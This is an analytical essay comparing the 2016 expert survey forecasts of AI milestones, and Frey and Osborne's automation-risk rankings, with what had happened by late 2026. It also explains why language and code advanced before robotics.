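The survey team contacted researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded. Each respondent predicted dates for only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so each task's forecast comes from a few dozen people at most. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, gives the full wording and the median answers in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

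The researchers estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the laboratories may not have tried.

Half of the researchers estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two sets of answers should have matched but often didn't. For producing a song good enough for the US Top 40, the first group's median estimate was ten years for a 50% chance, while the second group's median estimate was a 27.5% chance within ten years.

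| Task | Years until an even chance (first group) | Chance within ten years (second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 5.5 | 55% |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 10 | 50% |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 10 | 57.5% |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 30% |
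| Compose and record a Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% |
| Do the job of a truck driver | 10 | 50% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 35 | 5% |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 50 | 5% |

The Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. The truck driving question belongs to a separate set about whole occupations, in which machines had to do the job better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts warns against reading the two sets as one timeline, because people give later dates for an occupation than for a similar-sounding narrow task.

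### Did the researchers expect physical work first?

The first group's order is mixed. Two robot tasks, the truck driver's job, the Python code and the song tie at ten years, and the essay comes before all five. Laundry comes only eighteen months before the essay, based on fourteen people's answers about laundry and twenty people's about essays. Using means instead of medians reverses that order. *Forecasting AI Progress* by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, which reprints the 2016 answers in more detail, gives a mean of 15.1 years for laundry and 7.9 for the essay, because at least one researcher expected laundry to take a century.

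The second group's answers were much closer to the physical-first order. It gave LEGO and laundry the best chances, and it thought the essay, the song and the bestseller were less likely within ten years than any of the physical tasks. The only exception was the Python code, which it rated as likely as truck driving and more likely than the 5 km race. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how the question was asked, though some may be chance because there were so few answers per task.

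Grace and colleagues averaged the two forms in their published results, which put laundry first at 5.6 years, followed by Python at 8.2, LEGO at 8.4, the essay at 9.6, the song at 11.4 and the race at 11.8. Physical tasks alternate with the others through most of the list.

Both groups put the bestseller and the two mathematical tasks last, far behind everything else, as people would if they judged how hard a task is for machines by how few humans can do it.

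### Levermore's score

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the first group's forecasts for all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that ten tasks had become feasible by then and estimated that the group had expected about nine.

He measured their accuracy with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the task happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the task happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect. The researchers scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

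Levermore then changed the forecasts to see what would make them worse. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers had judged the general pace fairly well. To test the order, he randomly reassigned the same forecasts among the tasks, which gave a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would advance fastest.

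This is very slight evidence, because he shuffled the forecasts only once. His method is simple enough to calculate the results for every possible shuffle. He rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which leaves 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. If the ten successes fall at random among the 32 tasks, the average score is about 0.27, so his shuffle did worse than average. The researchers' forecasts probably contained some information about the order, but about 11% of random shuffles do at least as well.

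Levermore thought text and code had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while robotics and games had advanced more slowly. The researchers had estimated an even chance that within ten years machines would answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access, and he believed this had already happened. He counted none of the three robot tasks as done.

Games are harder to judge. The researchers were nearly right about poker. They expected an even chance of a winning program in three years, and Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019. They estimated four years for new levels of *Angry Birds*, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, but no program had beaten the best human players by 2022. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), academic teams with modest computers had won most of the yearly contests,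 so a large laboratory might have managed it. The contest organisers doubted this because they thought the usual methods were poorly suited to the game.

Careful judges can also disagree about whether a milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues counted the milestone for old Atari games as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark. Three years later, Levermore counted it as unmet. He described his judgments as somewhat subjective and said the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from seven to fifteen.

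His cut-off date also mattered. He marked the school essay as unmet three months after ChatGPT came out. Two weeks after he published, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had earned the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam in American history, a test for high-school students that includes essays. Counting the essay as met worsens the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, barely better than they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

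### What had happened by December 2026

Four of the ten tasks need a closer look, because they lie outside the history of driving, housework, writing, code and music.

**Running.** In April 2025 the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took about two hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, ran the distance in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, also faster than the human record. It was racing other robots, so a strict judge could still ask for a race against the best human runners.

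**LEGO.** Nobody appears to have shown a general-purpose robot that can open any box and build the set inside. In 2025 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had two robot arms build small LEGO objects together, but the arms used a tool made for handling the bricks, and the survey ruled out specialised hardware.

**The Putnam**
The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest. The best student scored 90. In December, a program from the start-up Axiom solved all twelve problems in the 2025 contest, though it took longer on some than students are allowed. The researchers had given AI an even chance of performing this well by 2051.

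**Theorems.** In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced a proof for an open problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with little human help, and AI systems have proved harder results since. But to meet the milestone, a machine must produce good proofs routinely and on its own, and must also come up with the theorems. By late 2026 there was a reasonable case that AI could prove theorems fit for a top journal, and a weaker one that it could do the whole task, so it makes sense to score the task both ways.

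| Task | Even chance expected by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Late 2021 | No robot has clearly matched a shop worker's speed and neatness on mixed clothes |
| School essay | 2023 | Met by March 2023 |
| Python code | 2026 | Met in 2021 |
| LEGO | 2026 | Not met |
| 5 km race | 2026 | Met in April 2026, judging by pace |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | No fully generated song seems to have got there |
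| Truck driver | 2026 | Driverless trucks carry freight, but nobody has shown that they are cheaper than drivers |
| Bestseller | 2046 | Not met, as far as anyone knows |
| Putnam | 2051 | Met in November 2025 |
| Theorems | 2066 | Disputed |

The verdict on the song is the most debatable of the rest. The survey question was about a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and a generated song could be good enough without charting, because chart positions also depend on marketing and on whether listeners mind that a machine wrote the song. Counting only an actual hit is a stricter test than the survey's, but it avoids having to guess whether a song was good enough.

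### Pairwise agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of tasks whose forecast order matched the order in which they arrived. Three rules deal with ties and unfinished tasks:

- If the researchers gave two tasks the same date, the pair doesn't count.
- If one task has arrived and the other hasn't, the one that has arrived came first.
- If neither has arrived, the pair doesn't count.

For example, the first group of researchers expected AI to manage laundry in 5.5 years and Python code in 10. AI can now write Python code but can't yet do laundry, so they got the order of that pair wrong. They correctly expected the essay before the bestseller, since AI has managed the essay but not the bestseller. The pair of LEGO and the song doesn't count, because the two tied in the forecast and AI has managed neither.

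Ten tasks make 45 pairs. If theorems count as unmet, ties and unfinished tasks leave 23 usable pairs for the first group. The table gives the results for both groups, with theorems counted both as met and as unmet. For the second group, the task they gave a higher chance of being achieved within ten years counts as the one they expected first.

| | Theorems unmet | Theorems met in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
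| First group, who named years | 13 of 23 pairs right (57%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Second group, who gave chances | 13 of 28 (46%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |

Random guessing would get half of the pairs right on average, so none of these scores shows skill at ordering the ten tasks. The exact percentages mean little, because the pairs share tasks and one verdict on a task can change the results for several pairs. For example, if Aurora's first commercial driverless trips in May 2025 count as doing a truck driver's job, the first group's score rises from 57% to 62%.

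Most of the mistakes involve two tasks, however. If the theorems task is counted as unmet, the first group got ten pairs wrong, and nine of those include laundry or the Putnam. In the tenth, they expected the school essay before Python code. Without laundry and the Putnam, they got ten of eleven pairs right, though it is a little generous to remove a forecaster's two worst answers after the event.

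Mathematics also makes it harder to see how well the researchers ordered physical tasks relative to writing and coding, the comparison that matters most for the physical-first order. Comparing the four physical tasks (laundry, LEGO, the race and truck driving) with the essay, the code, the song and the bestseller gives six pairs that count for the first group. That group got four right, and both of its errors involved laundry. The second group, which answered a differently worded question about the same tasks and gave a nearly physical-first order, got only three of nine right, so its error rate was twice as high.

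### Which mistakes were serious?

Counting pairs treats every mistake as equally bad. A researcher who thought laundry was only slightly more likely than the essay to come first is penalized as much as one who was certain. The survey data can distinguish these cases, because the first group of respondents also gave the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of AI doing a task.

One way to use those answers is to fit a log-normal curve to each task. This is an ordinary bell curve drawn over the logarithm of the waiting time, which suits dates of invention because a task can't take less than no time but can take very much longer than expected. Each curve has a midpoint *m* and a spread *s*. For laundry, the 10% and 90% answers were 2 and 10 years, so

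*m* = (ln 2 + ln 10) / 2 = 1.50

*s* = (ln 10 − ln 2) / 2.56 = 0.63

where 2.56 is the number of standard deviations between the 10% and 90% points of any bell curve.

| Task | 10% chance | 90% chance | *m* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2 years | 10 years | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| School essay | 2 years | 15 years | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Putnam | 15 years | 55 years | 3.36 | 0.51 |

If the two waiting times are independent, the chance that task A arrives before task B is

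Φ( (*m*B − *m*A) / √(*s*A² + *s*B²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. For laundry and the essay, the sum in the brackets is 0.20 divided by 1.01, or 0.20, and Φ turns this into 58%. For laundry and the Putnam it is 1.86 divided by 0.81, or 2.30, which gives 99%.

The researchers were wrong both times, but only the second mistake is serious. They gave laundry 58%, and forecasts made at 58% should be wrong 42% of the time, so bad luck is a fair explanation. Only one in a hundred forecasts made at 99% should be wrong, so the second mistake is strong evidence that the researchers had misunderstood something about the two tasks.

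The same curves show that the forecast underestimated progress in mathematics by more than it overestimated progress on laundry. They give a chance of about 9% that laundry would still be unsolved in December 2026, ten and a half years after the survey, and a chance of between 1% and 2% that there would be a Putnam-winning program by November 2025.

The assumption that the two dates are independent is doubtful, because faster computers or more money would probably bring both tasks forward. If the dates move together, the forecast order becomes more certain, because a general speed-up is less likely to change which task comes first. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the waiting times, the chance that laundry comes before the essay rises from 58% to 61%, and the chance that it comes before the Putnam rises above 99%.

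The choice of curve also matters. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining different people's curves both require judgement. For simplicity, the calculation here fits one curve to the whole group's medians, which mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Other choices could put the 58% figure on either side of 50%. They are unlikely to make the Putnam forecast look right, since the second group, which answered the other form of the question, gave the Putnam a 5% chance within ten years, against 55% for laundry.

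### How the expected order changed after 2016

Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of 296 researchers about many of the same tasks in late 2019 and early 2020. The table compares the median number of years, counted from each survey, until there was an even chance that AI could do each task.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 10 | 5.5 |
| LEGO | 10 | 9 |
| Laundry | 5.5 | 10 |
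| History essay | 7 | 10 |
| Python code | 10 | 10 |
| Putnam | 35 | 12.5 |
| Bestseller | 30 | 15 |
| Theorems | 50 | 20 |

Researchers now expected the tasks at the bottom of the list much sooner, which greatly narrowed the gap between top and bottom. They expected the Putnam before the bestseller, reversing the earlier order, and laundry at about the same time as the essay and the code rather than before them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models, such as Google's BERT of 2018, may explain why the bestseller seemed nearer.

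Some of the change in the forecasts comes from changes in the questions. In 2019 a task had to be "achieved and made public", not just feasible, so a later date for laundry doesn't prove that researchers had lost confidence in robots. The essay also had to be ten pages long and written for a college class, and the LEGO robot could now use specialised hardware. An earlier date for a task that had become harder is better evidence that researchers had changed their minds. Among those who gave probabilities, the median for the essay within ten years rose from 25% to 85%, and for laundry from 55% to 80%, so the essay was slightly ahead of laundry before GPT-3 existed.

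The new order was no more accurate overall. On the eight tasks in the table, counting theorems as not yet achieved, the 2019 researchers who named years put eight of fifteen pairs in the right order, compared with nine of sixteen for the 2016 researchers. Their date for the Putnam was much closer, but they now expected a hit song before any code or essay. The eleven people who dated Python code gave a median of ten years, but GitHub released its preview of Copilot less than two years later.

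The next two surveys went out in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey, with about 250 estimates for each task. Its forecasts for single tasks are therefore much less noisy than those from 2016, which were each based on a few dozen answers at most.

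ChatGPT seems to have changed the researchers' views of the distant future more than their views of particular tasks. Between the two surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The average date for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Shifts of that size can change the order of tasks with similar dates, but not of tasks expected decades apart.

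By 2023 only six of 39 tasks had a date more than ten years away:

- replicating a machine learning paper, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12 years each)
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years)
- carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up (19 years)
- proving theorems fit for a top journal (22 years)
- solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years)

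Writing a bestseller and winning the Putnam math competition were no longer among the tasks expected to take longest. Wiring a house was a new question, and the only one of the six listed tasks that requires physical work. The researchers now expected it to take longer than writing a bestselling novel, the opposite of what we would expect if AI mastered physical tasks first. But they still expected research and mathematics to take longest, and their forecast for theorems was about 2045. If AI met that milestone in 2026, that forecast was almost two decades too late, even though they made it only three years earlier.

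The researchers' wiring forecast had little effect on their views about jobs. In the survey, some of them also named an occupation that they expected machines to be among the last to take over. They chose computing and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Electricians and other building workers were not in the top five.

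## How well did rankings of jobs by automation risk predict the order?

Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, scored whole occupations for automation risk, while respondents to the surveys of AI researchers mostly gave dates for single tasks. Frey and Osborne released *The Future of Employment* in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2017. Their ranking put drivers near the top and writers and artists near the bottom. It was a poor guide to where people would use AI, but the jobs it rated safest have so far held up better than the others.

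### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

In 2003 Autor and colleagues had given driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as examples of nonroutine tasks. By 2013 machines could do a good deal of both, so Frey and Osborne dropped the assumption that computers could replace people only in routine work. They argued that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task that avoided their three bottlenecks. They turned this argument into scores in five steps:

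1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations, covering about 138 million American jobs, from O*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor.
2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They marked an occupation 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't.
3. They described every occupation with nine O*NET ratings related to the bottlenecks. Three covered perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces), two covered creativity (originality and fine arts), and four covered social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
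4. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to predict the 70 marks from the nine ratings.
5. They used the classifier to calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations.

The classifier first gives each occupation a number, *f*, chosen so that occupations with similar ratings get similar numbers. It then converts *f* into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

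An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 3 gives 95%. An occupation unlike any of the 70 examples gets a probability close to 50%, because the classifier has nothing to compare it with.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and checking it on the rest, and they repeated this a hundred times. When one occupation they had labelled automatable was compared with one they had labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the classifier could reproduce their judgements, but not that the judgements were right. If they had misjudged creative work, the classifier would have learned the mistake and applied it to hundreds of other jobs.

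The classifier's scores sometimes contradicted Frey and Osborne's own labels. Osborne's slides show that they labelled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 94% chance of automation. They treated such differences as possible corrections to their own errors. Most restaurants still employ waiters, so in this case their original label has been more accurate than the score.

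Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a 70% or higher probability of automation as high risk. These occupations employed 47% of American workers, a figure that newspapers and governments repeated for years. Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", but did not forecast how many people each occupation would employ.

### Drivers near the top, artists near the bottom

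| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% |
| Forklift and other industrial truck operators | 93% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% |
| Technical writers | 89% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Dishwashers | 77% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% |
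| Writers and authors | 4% |
| Painters, sculptors and illustrators | 4% |

Programmers and developers have separate scores because American job statistics distinguish people who write code to a given design from people who design the software.

Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. In a first wave, machines would replace most transport, logistics, office support and factory workers. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity and perception. A second wave, affecting managers, scientists and artists, would come only once machines had creative and social intelligence. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, from a talk based on the paper, Frey and Osborne asked what people would still be good for once machines could drive, serve customers and search data, and answered that it would be creativity and social intelligence.

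These waves are much closer to the physical-first order than the three bottlenecks are. The bottlenecks place both handling objects and creative work at the end, while in the job scores, cleaning and dishwashing come well before translating and painting. Only a few jobs, such as technical writing, are exceptions.

Average ratings for the three risk groups help explain the difference. O*NET rates jobs from 0 to 100 on each quality, and a higher rating means the job demands more of it.

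| Rating | Low-risk jobs | Medium-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |

Jobs that needed originality or social skill usually got low scores, as the theory implied, but jobs that needed skilled hands usually got high ones, even though dexterity was also supposed to be a bottleneck to automation. Dexterity may have lowered the scores of some jobs, such as surgeon, but it did little to lower the scores of manual jobs overall.

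The paper predicted the automation of programming better in its text than in its scores. Frey and Osborne wrote that large databases of code might eventually allow "algorithms that learn how to write programs", and that software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable. This fairly describes how coding assistants came about. But the classifier could not account for their point about code, because none of the nine ratings measured how much data existed for a job. Frey and Osborne themselves considered data the main requirement for automation outside the bottlenecks.

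### What Frey and Osborne changed in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne (2023) asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They concluded that AI had weakened all three bottlenecks without removing any, and that language models had done most to weaken the social and creative ones.

| Bottleneck | What machines could now do | What they still couldn't |
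|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Remote, one-off dealings, such as telemarketing | Build trust in person and over time |
| Creative intelligence | Recombine existing ideas, as in another Batman plot | Have a radically new idea |
| Perception and manipulation | Work in places that engineers can simplify, such as warehouses | Cope with messy places where mistakes are dangerous |

Frey and Osborne argued that a program needs a target to be creative. It can learn to imitate Impressionist painters by comparing its pictures with theirs, but no collection of Impressionist paintings would have led it to Marcel Duchamp's idea of presenting a urinal as sculpture in 1917. They asked what a program should optimise for if the goal is something entirely new. A partial answer has since come from mathematics where, unlike in conceptual art, new work can be checked. GPT-5.2's proof for an open Erdős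 problem is an example.

For physical work, they argued mainly from the harm that mistakes can do. Nobody can undo a fatal crash the way a person can delete a reference that ChatGPT has invented. They therefore expected companies to use AI in customer service and warehouses before using it on public roads.

They described this as the conclusion they had reached in 2013. That is true for repair work and other jobs that need dexterity in awkward places, but for driving it nearly reversed their earlier view, because in 2013 they had put most transport workers in the first wave. They also became more cautious about driving shortly before Waymo's rides began to multiply. Their guess that language models might be close to their upper limit was worse. Within about two years, models were scoring higher than the best students in the Putnam contest.

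### Later indices turned the ranking over

An exposure index scores each occupation by how far a technology could do or speed up its tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, a researcher at OpenAI, and her colleagues built one for language models. They had people and GPT-4 judge whether access to a model could halve the time a task takes. According to Schaal's summary, 80% of American workers have some exposure, and 19% are exposed in at least half of their tasks. A task counts as exposed even if the model only speeds it up. This is a much weaker requirement than Frey and Osborne's, under which machines had to do the entire job.

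Schaal's own index from 2025 starts from four theories of what makes a task easy for AI:

- People differ widely in how well they do it, which suggests that evolution has not perfected the skill.
- Plenty of data exists to learn from.
- It needs little tacit knowledge.
- The human brain has no special advantage at it.

Three language models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks on each point, and Schaal averaged the scores for each occupation. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Graphic designers were among the five most exposed occupations, and people who repair power lines were among the five least exposed. The order for these jobs is roughly the reverse of the order in Frey and Osborne's waves.

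Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. He also says it is negatively correlated with three indices from before language models: Frey and Osborne's, one by Edward Felten and colleagues, and one by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. His table only weakly supports this, because its negative signs come from a regression on nine measures at once, which shows what each index adds when the others stay fixed. An older index could rise and fall with Schaal's and still get a negative sign if Eloundou's ratings already accounted for what the two had in common. In his abstract, Schaal more cautiously calls the relationship "non-positive".

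Frey and Osborne's order looks like a natural guess given the longer history of technology. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a study that compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with the tasks in each job, much as Webb had done for AI. Throughout that period, new technology threatened manual tasks most, although cognitive tasks became steadily more exposed from about the mid-twentieth century. Using their model, the researchers project that AI will reduce demand for office and professional workers relative to manual workers over the next five to ten years.

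Eloundou and Schaal both used language models to rate the tasks in the same database, so their ratings could easily agree because they share the same mistakes. Records of what people do with AI are better evidence. Schaal cites a study by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, who found that Eloundou's ratings matched the use of the company's chatbot with a correlation above 0.7. The ratings were therefore a good guide to where people would use language models, but neither this correlation nor the agreement between the ratings shows what has happened to workers or whether they would lose their jobs.

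### What happened to the jobs between 2019 and 2024

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared both kinds of ranking with official employment figures. It took Tomlinson's lists of the 40 occupations where Microsoft's chatbot was most applicable and the 40 where it was least applicable, and matched 70 of the 80 to Frey and Osborne's scores.

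Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations where AI was most applicable, from about 8.3 million to 8.6 million, and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable. If exposure to AI predicted job losses, the opposite would have been expected. Average wages rose by more than 20% in both groups, before adjusting for inflation.

Frey and Osborne's scores did better. The table gives the paper's average for each risk group and two figures calculated from its job-by-job results: the change in the median occupation and the number of occupations on Microsoft's list of those where AI is most applicable.

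| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | On the most-applicable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 15 |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 9 |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 12 |

Twelve of the sixteen occupations that Frey and Osborne considered safe, including writers, editors and mathematicians, are among those where a chatbot is most useful. Frey and Osborne were wrong about where AI would be applied, but employment still did best in their low-risk group.

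Small occupations can shift these averages a lot because every occupation counts equally, whatever its size. Fashion models had a 98% risk score, and in 2023 Frey and Osborne cited them as an early example of generative AI's effects, since companies had begun to use digital models. But employment of human models rose by 131%. Leaving them out lowers the high-risk average from −3% to about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. The low-risk average depends heavily on two specialised jobs, prosthodontists (dentists who replace teeth) and fire service supervisors. The median low-risk occupation hardly grew.

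Results for individual jobs were also mixed. Telemarketing, which Frey and Osborne rated at 99% risk, lost half of its workers, and proofreading, at 84%, lost a third. But employment of forklift and similar operators, at 93%, grew by 28%, while employment of translators, at only 38%, fell by 9%. The pandemic disrupted many of these jobs, and ChatGPT was available for only the last two years of the period, so Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused the changes. Their sample has no truck drivers, taxi drivers or computer programmers, so they can't compare driving with coding.

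### Young workers in exposed jobs

More recent data show a problem that totals for whole occupations can hide. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly payroll records from ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees up to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure ratings.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it had grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

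This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more of them. Employment fell most in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, according to Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In jobs where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results for young workers when they repeated the analysis with other indices in place of Eloundou's ratings, including Felten's and Brynjolfsson's own from before ChatGPT. They didn't try Frey and Osborne's scores. Felten's and Brynjolfsson's are two of the three older indices that Schaal describes as negatively related to his, which is another reason not to judge an index by whether it agrees with the rest.

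Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reported that the most prominent sceptic is Daron Acemoglu, whose models imply much smaller productivity gains than Brynjolfsson's. Other possible causes include the rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and cutbacks at firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made it harder to train beginners, and school closures may have left graduates less prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, and adjusting for each possible cause.

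| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three together | 8, too uncertain to rule out zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, and excluding technology firms or computer jobs makes little difference. Education is the most serious alternative explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. But that adjustment is hard to interpret. It removes part of AI's own effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, but it is correct to remove the pandemic's effect if the pandemic damaged students' education.

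The timing doesn't settle the question either. Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, then began declining relative to other jobs in 2020. By November 2022 they were back to their relative position of 2018 and 2019. They then fell about another 17 points, which is more than a return to normal would explain. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT can't have caused any decline before December of that year.

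The biggest doubt is whether the gap is as large nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a national census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP customers in the sample are mostly larger firms and employ an unusually high share of people in exposed jobs. It is reasonable to think that beginners in some exposed jobs are finding it harder to get hired, partly because of AI, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans.

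If AI is part of the reason, its effect differs from the one Frey and Osborne expected in 2023. They thought language models would help novices compete with experienced writers and programmers, lowering the experienced workers' pay much as Uber had lowered taxi drivers' pay. In the payroll data, experienced workers have kept their jobs, base pay has changed little, and novices have fared worse.

### Did the old ranking fail on capability or on employment?

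The ranking was clearly wrong about capability when it placed dishwashers and cleaners ahead of programmers and translators. Translation and programming tools are widely used, while robots still can't do a cleaner's job unaided.

Driving and writing are harder to judge because Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do every task in a job. By that standard, they were right to rank taxi drivers as more at risk than writers, since some taxis now run without drivers but people still need to check AI writing. But the standard made the ranking a poor guide to where AI would matter first, because it ignored tools that help with only part of a job.

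The ranking hasn't failed on employment so far, but it has only been weakly tested. Low-risk occupations did best in a small sample over an unusual five years. Young software developers may be the most important exception, since Frey and Osborne considered their occupation very safe from automation. Their prediction about truck drivers can't be judged yet, because "a decade or two" from 2013 runs to 2033. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, and Aurora's driverless fleet is still tiny by comparison.

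## Why did language and code come first?

People had already written billions of pages of text and code before anyone trained a large model on them, but hardly anybody had recorded the hand movements needed to fold a shirt. That difference in data best explains why AI got better at writing and programming than at housework. The order also depended on how developers train the models, whether a computer can check the results, how serious a mistake can be, and how fast a product can reach its users. Driving needs a different explanation because engineers demonstrated driverless cars years before machines wrote well, and the cars fell behind only in wide use.

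### Text was already recorded

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. OpenAI collected the code for its first Copilot model from 54 million public projects on GitHub. A robot needs recordings that match what its cameras saw with what its motors did, and people have to make those recordings before it can learn from them.

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience.

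Someone who reads 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words.

Companies mostly produce training data for robots by teleoperation, in which a person guides a robot through a task by remote control. Eight hours of this work produce eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but exact three-dimensional finger movements are very hard to work out from flat images. Simulation works well for walking and backflips but badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

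Collecting the data could take far less than the 100,000 years in Goldberg's comparison. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from a similar figure of 70,000 years for one robot, then divides it by 1,000 for using 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by another ten for videos of people, which leaves about eight months. However, both factors of ten are guesses, and dividing by both assumes that simulation and video fill different gaps in the data. If neither captures how a gripper presses on an object, using both won't help much.

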